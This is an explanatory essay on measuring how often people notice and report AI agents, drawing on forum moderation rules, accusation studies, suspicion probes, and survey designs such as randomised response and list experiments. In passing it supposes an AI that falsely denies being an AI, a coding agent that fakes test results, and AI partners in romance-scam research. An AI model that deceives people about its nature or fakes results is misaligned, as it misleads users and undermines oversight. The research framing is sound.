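Several forum rules, including the r/changemyview rule against accusing others of bad faith, treat public accusations and private reports differently. The moderators of a community on Lemmy, a network of volunteer-run forums similar to Reddit, explain a similar rule in *A few words about Bots and Civility*. They count calling another user a bot or a paid actor as a personal attack, which breaks their first rule. They ask members who believe another user is a bot to report it, and say they will investigate, but they also warn against abusing the report system and remind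 members that real people hold radically different views. Members there risk less by reporting privately than by accusing someone publicly, but they still take some risk.

The *Guidelines* of Hacker News, a technology forum run by the investment firm Y Combinator, forbid generated comments. They also forbid insinuations about "astroturfing, shilling, brigading, foreign agents, and the like". The stated reason is that such remarks spoil the discussion and are usually mistaken. Worried members are supposed to email the moderators instead. They are also supposed to flag egregious comments rather than reply to them, and not to announce in a comment that they have flagged something.

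The guidelines aren't explicit about whether calling a comment AI-generated counts as an insinuation. The moderator dang wrote that downvoting or flagging suspected AI comments was fine, but that "calling out" was more of a grey area because there are many ways to get it wrong. He said he had just misjudged a case himself and wasn't sure how to make the rule precise. In an older comment, he had asked anyone who saw AI-generated comments to flag them and email the moderators.

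A researcher who reads only the threads on such a forum will miss most of the reports from members who follow the rules. Suppose 100 members notice an AI account, 20 flag it privately, and two others say so in the thread. The reporting rate is 22%, but the researcher sees only 2%. The instruction not to mention a flag widens this gap, because each private report then tends to replace a public one. If the moderators persuade more members to flag, members will seem less observant to the researcher.

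The rules don't remove all public accusations either. In May 2026, a Hacker News member started a discussion titled *How do we handle the rise of low quality "This is LLM" comments?*, and another member replied by quoting the rules on flagging. People who still make accusations openly either don't know the rules or don't care about them, and there is no reason to think they are the best at recognising AIs.

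### What public accusations measure

People on Twitter accused each other of being bots before ChatGPT existed, and the meaning of the accusation changed over time. In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) collected 22 million English-language replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot". A language model they trained on hand-labelled examples classified just over nine million of these as accusations. The words most closely associated with "bot" included "software", "script" and "machine" up to 2016, and "troll", "idiot" and "moron" from 2017. Early accusers were often responding to repetitive messages or canned replies from companies. In 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of tweets that drew accusations were about politics.

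To see whether the accusers were picking out automated accounts, Assenmacher and colleagues examined 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly called bots. They compared each account's number of accusers with its score from Botometer, a program that estimates how automated an account looks. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.23 before 2017 and 0.08 afterwards. In the later period, knowing that an account had ten accusers rather than two would therefore barely help predict its score.

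Botometer makes mistakes, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the accusers were wrong. Twitter had also deleted some accounts before the researchers could score them, and those may well have included the most obvious bots. Popular accounts also attract more accusers because more people see them. But none of this explains why the words people used in accusations shifted from describing machines to insulting people.

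LLMs made the problem harder because an AI no longer has to repeat itself. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (Miklian and Katsos, 2026) analysed 25 million Hacker News and Reddit comments from between 2023 and 2026. An LLM judged a sample of 7,500 possible accusations of AI use, and the researchers classified the purpose of 300 confirmed accusations. The share that used a pejorative label rose more than tenfold on both platforms, and 94% of the pejorative mentions involved the word "slop". Older words for fake posting, such as "shill" and "astroturf", did not show a similar rise, so a general increase in suspicion doesn't explain the change well.

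Miklian and Katsos then compared comments that drew an accusation with similar comments that did not. Features that statistically separate AI prose from human prose did not predict which human-written comments drew accusations. If accusers were reacting to machine-like writing, people who write that way should have been accused more often. Miklian and Katsos conclude that the accusations mostly police who belongs in the discussion. The test doesn't show how often accusers are right about comments that an AI did write, and readers can use clues outside the prose, such as an account's history. Still, the result gives researchers little reason to treat an accusation as a sign that somebody noticed an AI.

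People's sense of what sounds like AI also depends on where they are reading. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of 74 students in Vermont with the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for tagging articles as AI-generated. The students associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, while the editors associated it with enthusiasm and promotion. Both groups seemed to react to writing that didn't suit the setting. When the students read a short conversation in which one person remarked "this feels very chatgpt", some took it as a rebuke to the other person rather than a claim about who had written the text.

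Wikipedia is a useful comparison because tagging an article as suspected AI text is ordinary editorial work there, and everyone can see the tag. Morgenstern and colleagues found 11,882 tags placed by 797 editors between October 2024 and September 2026. Of the tags that could be traced to an editor, three editors placed 70%, and the other 794 placed about four each. If those three had stopped, the number of tags could have fallen by more than two-thirds even if just as many readers had noticed AI text.

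The effort of tagging also seems to have changed. Only 52 of the 2,717 tags added before December 2025 came with a written reason, compared with about 65% of later tags. Morgenstern and colleagues suggest that such changes may reflect how much evidence editors feel they need to present. If so, E has risen. But the reasons have also become shorter, and a growing share of editors point to a community noticeboard instead of writing their own.

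Book reviewers have less to fear, since they will probably never deal with the author again. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 reviews with one to three stars, covering 78 Amazon bestsellers. Of these reviews, 4.4% alleged that an AI had written the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and 5.7% for gardening books. Some reviewers cited evidence, such as pasted chatbot replies or an author who didn't seem to exist, and others used "AI-generated" to mean that a book was shallow. Dibia could not tell whether books about AI attract more suspicion because of their subject or because AIs write more of them. The sample also leaves out four- and five-star reviews, where readers who suspected an AI but didn't mind would appear.

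Public accusations are a poor measure of how many people notice AI agents. They miss everyone who flagged the account privately or said nothing, and they include people who were mistaken or wanted to insult somebody. These errors don't cancel out, because they have different causes. A new rule against accusations can reduce them even as the number of AI agents grows, and an election can increase them on a forum that has no AI agents.

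### A setting where asking costs little

Conversations with the Indian crisis helpline were private, so clients could ask whether they were talking to an AI without accusing anyone in public. No rule forbade the question, and no bystander could ask it for them. They also had strong reason to want to know. If V is 10, asking takes an effort of 0.1 and there is no penalty, the threshold is 1%, so even a faint doubt would be worth voicing.

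The counsellors were human, yet the share of conversations in which clients voiced suspicion that they were talking to an AI more than tripled in under a year, to 2.6%. So even when people have little to lose by asking, the number of questions doesn't measure how many people notice an AI. People also ask when their suspicion is weak or mistaken, and someone who asks "Are you AI?" may think the answer is probably no. The low rate also doesn't show that clients held back, because most of them may never have doubted that they were talking to a person.

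Shah and colleagues found that 69% of the suspicions came up in the first half of the conversation. Counsellors responded with reassurance in 84.3% of cases, sometimes with a direct denial such as "I assure you; this is not ai!" After being reassured, 55% of clients seemed less suspicious and another 28% moved on. In the remaining 182 cases, the counsellor steered the conversation back to the client's problem, and 52% of those clients pressed the point, became frustrated or left.

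Shah and colleagues regard reassurance as the better response. But counsellors chose whom to reassure, and may have been more direct with clients who were easier to convince. Their reassurance was also true, while an AI instructed to pass as human could send the same sentence as a lie. Where people can easily ask whether they are talking to an AI, a false answer may dispel a correct suspicion within minutes, leaving them no reason to report it to anyone else.

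### Silence at work

An employee who sees a problem usually can't report it under a pseudonym, and has to keep working with whoever receives the report. In 2003, the management researchers Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an issue with a boss even though they thought it was important.

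Fear of a bad reputation, for instance as a troublemaker or complainer, was the most common reason, mentioned by about three in ten. Slightly fewer feared damaging a relationship. About a quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, and a similar share feared retaliation such as losing a promotion. Most of these reasons raise R, because a boss can resent even a correct complaint, so better evidence would not help much. A sense of futility lowers V, and a promise of protection would not change that.

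The 85% is the share of people who had kept quiet about something important at least once, not how often employees stay silent. Someone who had raised 49 problems but not the fiftieth would count towards it, despite a reporting rate of 98%. Forty interviews also can't show how common each reason is among employees in general, and people may find it easier to admit to fearing a boss than to not caring.

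In 2013, Michael Knoll and Rolf van Dick published a questionnaire to measure silence out of fear separately from silence out of resignation. It adds two further motives, protecting colleagues and keeping an advantage for oneself. A complaint about an AI agent can also expose the person who set it up or approved its work, so someone with no fear for their own position may still keep quiet to protect that colleague.

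*The Voice Bystander Effect* (Hussain et al., 2019) combined a survey at a large American company with two experiments. It found that employees were less likely to tell a manager about a problem when they believed their colleagues also knew of it, because each felt less responsible for raising it. A fault that a whole team has seen may therefore take longer to reach management than one that only one engineer has seen.

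## Asking people afterwards whether they suspected anything

People who noticed an AI but kept quiet may still say so if asked after the conversation. Psychologists who mislead participants about the purpose of an experiment often finish with a suspicion probe, a question or short interview to find out who saw through the deception. In a study of AI agents, a probe could give a noticing rate that doesn't depend on complaints. But answering a probe truthfully is also reporting, and people hold back there too.

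### From open questions to pointed ones

The simplest method is to ask a single question. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), participants played ten rounds of a bargaining game against opponents labelled "Human" or "AI" on screen, although every player was human. Before revealing this, the researchers asked participants whether they had doubted that the opponents labelled "AI" were AIs, and 204 of 2,227 (9.2%) said they had. Some of the 204 may have begun to doubt only when they read the question, and other participants may have had doubts but denied them.

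A funnel interview starts with questions that contain no hint and becomes more pointed. For a study in which people chat with teammates, one of them secretly an AI, it might run like this:

| Question | What it gains | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| What was this study about? | Anyone who mentions AI thought of it unaided | Misses people who noticed the AI but thought the study was about teamwork |
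| Did anything in the chat seem odd? | Reaches people who noticed something and thought it irrelevant | Suggests that something was odd |
| Did you have doubts about who your teammates were? | Picks up vague doubts about identity | Suggests that somebody was posing |
| Did you think a teammate was an AI? | Gets a clear answer from everyone | Supplies the answer, which people can adopt |

Because each question affects the answers to later ones, participants should answer each on a separate screen, without being able to go back. The researcher then records the question at which each person first mentioned an AI. Suppose 200 people chat with an AI, and 10 mention it at the opening question, 20 more when asked about oddities, and 50 more only at the last question. The noticing rate could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, even if everybody is honest. A comparison group with only human teammates narrows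 this range. If 40 of 200 people in that group also first say yes at the last question, most of the 50 probably said yes because of the question, not because they had noticed the AI.

The psychiatrist Martin Orne recommended the same order in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962). He advised interviewers to begin with "What do you think that the experiment is about?", to ask specific questions only much later, and to press people who answered "I don't know" to guess. Orne found that most students, when pressed, had definite ideas about the hypothesis. However, a student may invent an idea on the spot to satisfy the interviewer.

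Orne also suggested describing the procedure to people who don't take part and asking them what the experiment is about. If 15% of people who only read a description of the team chat guess that a teammate is an AI, then people can guess this from the set-up alone, and a participant who makes the same guess may not have noticed anything in the AI's messages.

Some recent AI studies use parts of the funnel. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) had people talk to an AI assistant with a hidden incentive and, before revealing the incentive, asked them an open question about what they thought the assistant was trying to achieve. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), interviewers revealed a chatbot's conversational strategies in stages, to record what people had originally believed before the new information changed how they remembered it.

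### The pact of ignorance

Even a well-ordered funnel of questions depends on honest answers, and Orne thought participants had good reasons not to give them. People who join an experiment want it to succeed. Orne told some acquaintances to do five push-ups, and those he had first asked for a favour responded "Why?", while those he had asked to take part in an experiment responded "Where?"

Participants also know that they aren't supposed to see through the story, and that the researcher may discard their data if they do. The researcher doesn't want to hear that they did, because every discarded participant has to be replaced. Orne called the result a "pact of ignorance". In his example, an experimenter asks, "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?", hears the expected "No", and drops the subject. (A confederate poses as a fellow participant but works for the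 researchers.) In *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, Orne (1969) added that participants who voice disbelief may feel they are calling the experimenter a liar, and he proposed that somebody else conduct the interview. Yet in a survey of 77 researchers who used deception, 57% said that the experimenter asked the questions in person, and none used a third party.

Students described similar worries when researchers gave 456 of them scenarios in which a participant learns too much, and asked what would influence whether they told the experimenter. Of these students, 44% worried about ruining the study, 39% about losing their credit or payment, 35% about getting somebody else into trouble, and 26% about looking like a fool. Only the last worry depends on being wrong, so the others can keep even someone who is certain from speaking up, much as a ban on all accusations does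 in a forum. Worrying about ruining the study could also persuade a conscientious student to own up.

### Telling participants the secret

To measure how many people conceal what they know about an experiment, psychologists had a confederate pose as someone who had already taken part and tell participants its secret before they began. Afterwards the experimenter asked participants whether they had heard anything about the study. Anyone who had listened to the confederate and answered "no" was failing to report what they knew. The noticing rate was close to 100% by design, so the share who admitted knowing the secret directly measured the reporting rate, r.

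Often, very few participants who had been told about an experiment admitted it when asked afterwards. One of 16 did in an experiment that Levy published in 1967, and one of 81 in an experiment by Sagarin, Rhoads and Cialdini in 1998. In *The good-subject effect* (2008), Nichols and Maner had a confederate tell 100 people the supposed hypothesis, and none admitted it. The participants also tended to behave in ways that confirmed the hypothesis, as Orne would have expected, although this depended on their attitude to the experiment and the experimenter. Newberry had found more honesty in 1973, with between 30% and 80% of his participants lying, depending on how he asked. They were more truthful on a questionnaire than face to face.

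*Probing Suspicion Among Participants in Deception Research* (Taylor and Shepperd, 1996) describes a trial run with seven students and a graduate student who stood in for a missing eighth. While the experimenter was out of the room, the seven compared the feedback they had each received and realised it was false. The experimenter later told them that the study had involved deception and asked three times whether they had suspected anything, but none of them said they had. Before being asked, six of the seven had also filled in a questionnaire as if they still believed the feedback.

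But the experimenter had told the students not to talk to one another, so admitting what they had discovered meant admitting that they had talked. They had also made the discovery together, and each could see the others keeping quiet. Even if all seven had decided independently, their denials would be compatible with a reporting rate as high as 35%.

A later pair of experiments tested ways to get more honest answers. In the first, 624 psychology students took a test of social perception and received a false score. A confederate had warned 313 of them that the scores were a trick. Raters then used each student's answers to grade awareness of the deception from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The warned students' ratings were only slightly higher than the rest. Answering on a computer instead of to an interviewer raised the ratings a little, as did offering a $5 gift certificate for naming the study's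 true purpose.

In the second experiment, with 139 students, the researchers stressed how much science depends on honest answers, asked more questions, and made everyone spend at least five minutes on them alone at a computer. Of the 69 students who got a warning, 36 (52%) scored 4 or 5. The cover story was also new, and the confederate spoke to students in a quieter place, so it isn't clear which change helped. Some of the 36 might also have seen through the cover story without the warning.

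Students were much more willing to say that they had seen through the deception than that somebody had tipped them off. Offering extra course credit for naming the study's true purpose made them more likely to reveal their awareness but less likely to mention the tip, perhaps because they feared losing the credit. In the older results, the one student in 81 had to admit to receiving inside information, which could get another student into trouble. A person who says "I thought Kevin was a bot" doesn't expose an informant, so for AI agents 52% is probably a better guide than 1%, though still a rough one.

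### Correcting a probe for people who deny what they know

If researchers know what share of people who know something will admit it, they can correct for those who won't. A study of AI teammates would need three randomly assigned groups: one with only human teammates, one with an AI teammate, and one with an AI teammate that a confederate tells them about beforehand. Everyone then answers the same probe. Let F, H and a be the shares of these groups, in that order, who say they thought a teammate was an AI.

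In the group with an undisclosed AI, a fraction d notices it, and these people say yes at the rate a. As before, the others say yes at the rate F. So:

H = d × a + (1 − d) × F

Solving for the noticing rate gives:

d = (H − F) / (a − F)

Suppose each group has 200 people, and 16 say yes in the human group (8%), 46 in the AI group (23%) and 100 in the tipped-off group (50%). d is 0.15/0.42, or about 36%, well above the 23% of the AI group who said yes. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 20% to 52%, because the division magnifies the random error in all three percentages.

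The result depends heavily on a. If everyone who knows says so, a is 100% and the formula becomes the one given earlier for honest answers.

| Share of people who know and say so (a) | Estimated noticing rate (d) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 30% | 68% |
| 23% | 100% |

If a falls below 23%, the formula gives an impossible noticing rate of more than 100%. At an admission rate of one in 81, the formula would be useless, because the tipped-off group would say yes less often than people who had met no AI.

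The correction also assumes that people who work out the truth are as willing to say so as people who are told. They may be more willing, since they have no informant to protect and may be proud of having guessed. If 80% of them would say so, the true noticing rate in the example is 21%, and correcting with the tipped-off group's rate greatly overestimates it. Or they may be less willing, because a hunch about a teammate's prose is much less certain than a tip. If only 30% would say so, the true rate is 68%.

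*Demand Characteristics and three conceptions of the frequently deceived subject* (Calder, 1970) similarly found that going through a deceptive experiment affected participants differently from merely knowing that experiments can be deceptive. An AI study could reduce the problem by planting a clue instead of giving a tip. For example, the AI could paste a sentence into the chat that only a chatbot would write, and the researchers could check how many of the people shown it later said they had suspected something. Some people would miss the clue, however, so a "no" could still mean either that they suspected nothing or that they didn't report their suspicion.

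A similar error occurs because some people won't be listening to the confederate, or will think the confederate is joking. They will honestly answer "no" when asked whether they suspected anything, which lowers a and raises the estimate of d.

Few researchers test their probes. *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes* (Barrett, Neuberg and Luce, 2023) sets out the problems with the method. According to the Association for Psychological Science's article *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?*, Barrett and colleagues reviewed 1,130 studies in a leading social psychology journal and found that 75% reported using deception but only 12% reported using a probe. In the same article, the psychologist David Chester says researchers should stop using probes to decide whose data to exclude until the probes have been validated. His objection applies less to a study that measures its own admission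 rate, but the researchers would still have to defend the assumption that people who were tipped off are as honest about it as people who found out for themselves.

### Claiming to have known all along

If researchers ask after revealing that there was an AI, they can overestimate how many people suspected it. People who had no suspicion may remember having one, or claim one to avoid looking gullible.

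The experiment with 624 students shows signs of this. When the researchers questioned everyone again after explaining the deception, average awareness rose from 1.78 to 2.32. It rose by a similar amount whether or not a confederate had warned the student. Some students may have had suspicions that they now felt free to admit. But only students who had received a tip became more likely to mention one, so they weren't simply agreeing with whatever the researchers asked. They may have found it easier to revise a vague memory of what they had thought than to invent a conversation.

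People can misremember concrete things as well. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 509 people chatted with a chatbot that carried no AI label, and 150 of them (29.5%) later said they had seen one. Nearly all knew they had been talking to a chatbot, so they may have assumed there was a label. Among people who did see the label, 97.8% said so, which would have looked like almost perfect memory without the unlabelled group for comparison.

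There is also evidence that people don't invent suspicions when asked. *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* describes two experiments in which researchers admitted to some participants, but not others, that they had deceived them, and then asked about suspicion. The admission did not increase the suspicion people reported, and what they said they had suspected did not match what the researchers had admitted. This is a more direct test than questioning the same students twice, and it suggests that a probe alone is unlikely to create many false claims. It is less certain that this holds after people are told that a particular teammate was an AI, because they then have specific messages to reinterpret.

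In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied how romance scammers could use AI. For a week, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. At the end they rated how much they trusted each partner, and on average they trusted the AI more. The researchers then told them that one partner was an AI and asked which, and 20 of the 22 chose correctly. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight bias, in which people who learn the truth reinterpret oddities they had overlooked or explained away.

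Hindsight can't explain why 20 people picked the right partner, though it can explain why someone feels that the AI was obvious all along. Guessing would produce a score that good about once in 16,500 attempts. Either the messages contained clues that people could use once they knew to look, or people had already suspected the AI and nobody had asked them. The survey can't separate these explanations because it had no question about suspicion before the disclosure.

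During the week, at least one participant wondered whether the partner was an AI because his answers were so caring, and asked him whether he was using AI to reply. He said he was typing between work projects, and the participant believed him. If the researchers had asked only on the last day, the participant might honestly have answered that the partner was human. The participant described these doubts after the reveal, when hindsight could have affected the account, but the saved chat shows that they asked the question at the time.

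Asking before disclosure removes the most obvious opportunity for hindsight, but it can't show when a suspicion began. As Orne pointed out in 1969, a participant may "catch on" only during the interview. A researcher could ask people every day how confident they are that each partner is human, but the question would put them on the alert for the rest of the week. Orne's solution was to permanently stop separate groups at different points and question them as if the experiment were over. In a week-long chat, one group might finish on day two, another on day four and another on day seven. This takes three times as many people, and it shows how suspicion grows across groups but not how any one person's mind changed.

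At work too, it matters whether people are questioned before or after they learn what happened. If a company tells its engineers that a coding agent faked some test results and then asks who noticed, an engineer who missed it may remember having doubts, and one who noticed but said nothing has a reason to deny it. The company will get better answers if it asks about that day's work before announcing what it found, and compares the answers with messages and code-review comments the engineers wrote at the time.

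Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to disclose a suspicion that they would otherwise keep to themselves. A prize for naming the study's purpose is a crude way to do this, because a wrong guess costs nothing and everybody may as well suggest something clever. Researchers can instead ask for the probability, q, that a given teammate is an AI, and pay according to how close it comes to the truth:

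payment = $10 × [1 − (x − q)²]

Here x is 1 if the teammate is an AI and 0 if not. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% can expect $7.90 for saying so, but only $7.00 for answering 0% and $3.00 for answering 100%. Honesty is therefore the best choice for anyone who wants the highest average payment. The offer should come after the open questions, because people learn from it that a teammate might be an AI, and before the disclosure, because afterwards anyone could collect the full $10. A few dollars may not persuade someone who thinks that admitting a suspicion will cost them their fee for the whole study.

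## How indirect questions hide the individual's answer

Someone who fears the consequences of admitting a suspicion may still answer honestly if nobody can tell from the answer what they suspected. Survey researchers have designed indirect questions that add noise to each person's answer to hide what that person thinks. Because the researchers know how much noise there is, they can subtract it from the total and work out what share of the group had the suspicion.

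Suppose 1,000 people have each spent a week in an online discussion group that included an AI with a human name. The researcher wants to know how many would agree with this statement:

*I thought one of the participants was an AI and told nobody.*

The word "thought" limits the statement to members who held a belief and leaves out those who only wondered for a moment. "Told nobody" leaves out members who wrote to the moderators and those who only mentioned it to a friend. The past tense refers to what members thought during the week, although reading the statement can still create a new suspicion, as any direct question about AI can.

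The second half of the statement also changes people's reasons for lying. Some people may like to claim that they spotted an AI because it makes them look perceptive. Admitting that they spotted it and kept quiet is less flattering, especially for staff whose job includes reporting problems. The answers are easier to interpret if nearly everyone who lies has a reason to lie in the same direction.

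In the examples below, the statement is true of 20% of the group.

### Randomised response

In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed giving each person a spinner that stops at the letter A with probability p and at B with probability 1 − p. People for whom the statement is true are group A, and everyone else is group B. Each person spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says "yes" if it points to their own group and "no" if it doesn't, without saying which letter came up.

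If p is 0.75, people in group A say "yes" 75% of the time and people in group B say it 25% of the time. Let π be the share of people in group A and λ the share who say "yes". Then:

λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives λ = π(2p − 1) + (1 − p), and so:

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If 350 of the 1,000 people say "yes", λ is 0.35 and π is (0.35 − 0.25)/0.5, or 20%.

About 150 of those 350 people belong to group A and 200 to group B. A "yes" therefore raises the chance that a person kept quiet about an AI from 20% to 43%, and a "no" lowers it to 8%. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) describes this protection as plausible deniability and relates the method to local differential privacy, which limits how much any single answer can reveal. With p at 0.75, people in group A are three times as likely to say "yes" as people in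 group B, so the usual measure of privacy loss, ε, is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

The protection makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of λ is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by 2p − 1 doubles it, so the standard error of π is 3.0 points. A direct question that everybody answered honestly would have a standard error of 1.3 points. The choice of p sets the balance between privacy and precision:

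| p | Chance that a person who says "yes" is in group A | Standard error with 1,000 people | People needed to match 1,000 honest direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct question) | 100% | 1.3 points | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 69% | 1.7 points | 1,900 |
| 0.75 | 43% | 3.0 points | 5,700 |
| 0.6 | 27% | 7.8 points | 38,500 |
| 0.5 | 20% | no estimate possible | – |

When p is 0.5, both groups say "yes" equally often, so the answers contain no information. Warner saw p as setting a tradeoff between respondents and the researcher. As p falls towards 0.5, each person has to reveal less, but the researcher has to recruit more people.

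The loss of precision is worst for rare attributes. If only 5% of the group had kept quiet about an AI, the standard error with p at 0.75 would still be 2.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval would include zero.

An imprecise method can still be more accurate than a direct question if enough people lie. In the example, randomised response has the smaller typical error if more than about one in seven members of group A would deny the statement when asked directly. If half would deny it, the direct question would give an estimate of about 10%, and asking more people would not bring it closer to the true 20%.

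This comparison assumes that everyone follows the spinner. A person who suspected nothing has to say "yes" a quarter of the time, which can feel like a false confession, and a person with something to hide can always say "no". Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2024), in *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering*, attribute some of the remaining evasion in such surveys to this reluctance. If everyone in group A said "no" whatever the spinner showed, 20% of the whole group would say "yes" and the formula would give −10%. A clearly negative estimate is a sign that people aren't following the instructions, but milder evasion only makes the estimate too low.

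### The crosswise model

In *Two new models for survey sampling with sensitive characteristic*, Yu, Tian and Tang (2008) replaced the spinner with a fact that people already know about themselves. They objected that Warner's method needs a device and is hard to use by post. It also leaves people answering a sensitive question whichever way the spinner lands, since group B is everyone who is not in group A.

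In their crosswise model, a person reads two statements together:

- I thought one of the participants was an AI and told nobody.
- My mother was born in October, November or December.

The person then chooses between "both are true or neither is true" and "exactly one is true". Assume that a quarter of mothers were born in those three months. The group divides as follows:

| | Mother born October–December (25%) | Mother born in another month (75%) |
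|---|---|---|
| Thought there was an AI and told nobody (20%) | Both true: 5% | Exactly one true: 15% |
| Anyone else (80%) | Exactly one true: 20% | Neither true: 60% |

"Exactly one" is the correct answer for 35% of people, the same share that said "yes" with the spinner. People in group A choose it if their mother was born outside those months, a 75% probability. People in group B choose it if she was born within them, a 25% probability. The mother's birthday replaces the spinner as the source of randomness and gives the same probabilities Warner used, so his formula and standard error apply unchanged.

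*A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson, 2021) describes a survey in Costa Rica that paired the same three birth months with a statement about bribing police officers. Its worked example starts from the share who choose the other answer, "both or neither". If that share is 65% and p is 0.25, the formula gives (0.65 − 0.75)/(−0.5), again 20%.

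The method works only if the researcher knows how common the harmless fact is and the fact is unrelated to the sensitive statement. The researcher also must not know whether the fact is true of any particular person. An employee's own birthday would be a bad choice, because a company usually has it on file and anyone who knew it could work out from the answer whether the sensitive statement was true.

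Sayed and colleagues describe a substitute that needs no personal facts and that researchers have used to survey elite athletes about doping. The person sees five two-digit numbers on a screen and memorises one. The screen then shows a second set of five, which includes either one or four of the original numbers. The statement "My number is in the second set" replaces the one about the mother. It has a known probability of being true, either 20% or 80%, but the computer has no record of which number the person picked.

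Neither "exactly one" nor "both or neither" sounds like a confession. Atsusaka and Stevenson regard this as an advantage, because an evasive person has no obviously safe answer to choose. The crosswise model hides which answer is incriminating better than the spinner does, but it gives no more mathematical protection. If someone answers "exactly one", the chance that they kept quiet about an AI still rises to 43%, and a suspicious employer could calculate that.

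However, people find the answers confusing, and some pick one at random, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. Others may always pick the same answer, which the extended crosswise model can detect by giving a random half of the people the opposite harmless statement, "My mother was born between January and September". If everyone follows the instructions, 35% of one half and 65% of the other choose "exactly one", which adds up to 100%. If a tenth of people choose it regardless, the shares rise to 41.5% and 68.5% and add up to 110%. Random answers leave the sum at 100%, so this check can't detect them.

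Yu and colleagues also proposed a triangular model, in which people tick a circle if both statements are false and a triangle otherwise. Everyone who kept quiet about an AI ticks the triangle, along with a quarter of the others. With 1,000 people, the standard error falls to 2.1 points, but half of the people who tick the triangle are now people who kept quiet, and the circle is an obviously safe answer. Reporting systems can use the same one-sided noise by randomly recording some "no" answers as "yes".

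### The list experiment

In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list are true of them, without saying which. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) illustrates the method with a 1991 American survey on racial prejudice. Interviewers read one group three things that might make people angry, such as a higher tax on petrol, and asked how many made them angry. A second group heard the same three things plus "a black family moving next door to you".

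For the discussion group, the researcher could randomly give half of the people this list:

- I read the discussion on a phone at least once.
- I wrote more messages than most other participants.
- I mostly read and rarely wrote.

The other half would get the same list with a fourth statement, "I thought one of the participants was an AI and told nobody". If the average count is 1.4 on the short list and 1.6 on the long one, the extra statement must have added 0.2 per person, so it is true of about 20% of people. Someone who answers "two" on the long list could be counting any two of the four statements.

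People find this method easier to understand than a spinner or a pair of statements, but it needs a much larger sample because the harmless statements make the counts vary and only half of the people see the sensitive one. If each half has 1,000 people and its counts have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or 4.5 points. The 95% confidence interval is then about ±8.8 points. Narrowing it to ±3 points would take about 8,500 people in each half.

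*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) found a similar loss of precision using average figures from past list experiments. With 2,000 people and a true rate of 50%, the standard error was 4.1 percentage points for a list experiment and 1.1 for a direct question. The list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision.

Subtracting the averages gives the right answer only under two assumptions, which Blair and Imai call "no design effect" and "no liars". A design effect occurs when the sensitive statement changes how people answer the harmless ones. "I enjoyed talking to the other participants" would be a poor choice for the short list, because reading about an AI might make people reconsider whether they did. If the sensitive statement led 5% of people to count one fewer harmless statement, the estimate would fall from 20% to 15%.

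The "no liars" assumption is that people include the sensitive statement in their count when it is true. This is least plausible for people whose honest count would reveal or suggest that the sensitive statement is true of them. A ceiling effect occurs when all four statements are true of someone. The honest answer, "four", reveals that the sensitive one is true, so the person may say "three". A floor effect occurs when none of the harmless statements is true and the honest answer is "one". If hardly anybody would agree with the harmless statements, that answer suggests that the sensitive one is true, so the person may say "zero".

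Both effects lower the estimate. Suppose all three harmless statements are true of 15% of people and none is true of another 15%, regardless of what they thought about the AI. If everyone in these two groups left out the sensitive statement, the estimate would fall from 20% to 14%.

A researcher can reduce the problem by choosing harmless statements that are seldom true of the same person. For example, someone who wrote more than most participants probably didn't just read, so most people will agree with one of those two statements and few with both. The counts then cluster in the middle of the scale, so fewer people are at the ends and the average is more precise. If each of three unrelated statements is true of half the people, a quarter of the people are at one end or the other, and the interval with 1,000 people per list is ±8.0 points. If two of the statements are exact opposites, nobody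 is at either end of the short list and the interval shrinks to ±5.0 points.

But exact opposites also make it easier to infer an individual's answer. One of the two is always true, so the count on the short list can only be one or two. A count of three on the long list then proves that the sensitive statement is true, and half of the people for whom it is true would have to give that answer. The harmless statements should therefore only partly exclude each other, because the variation that makes a list experiment imprecise also hides individual answers.

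Another way to gain precision is to give everyone two lists of different harmless statements and add the sensitive statement to one of them at random. This double list halves the variance, because everyone sees the sensitive statement once. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used this method to ask workers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study. They chose the harmless statements after two pilots, so that each list had one that many people would agree with, one that some would and one that few would. Everyone had to get a practice count right before seeing the lists.

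The double list gave an estimate of 14.2% from 1,996 people, with a 95% interval from 9.7% to 18.7%. A direct question to 504 other workers gave 11.3%, with an interval from 8.7% to 14.3%. The list had nearly four times as many people but a wider interval, so its variance per person was about ten times as large. The 3-point gap between the estimates could easily be chance, and the experiment can't show whether workers hid anything when asked directly.

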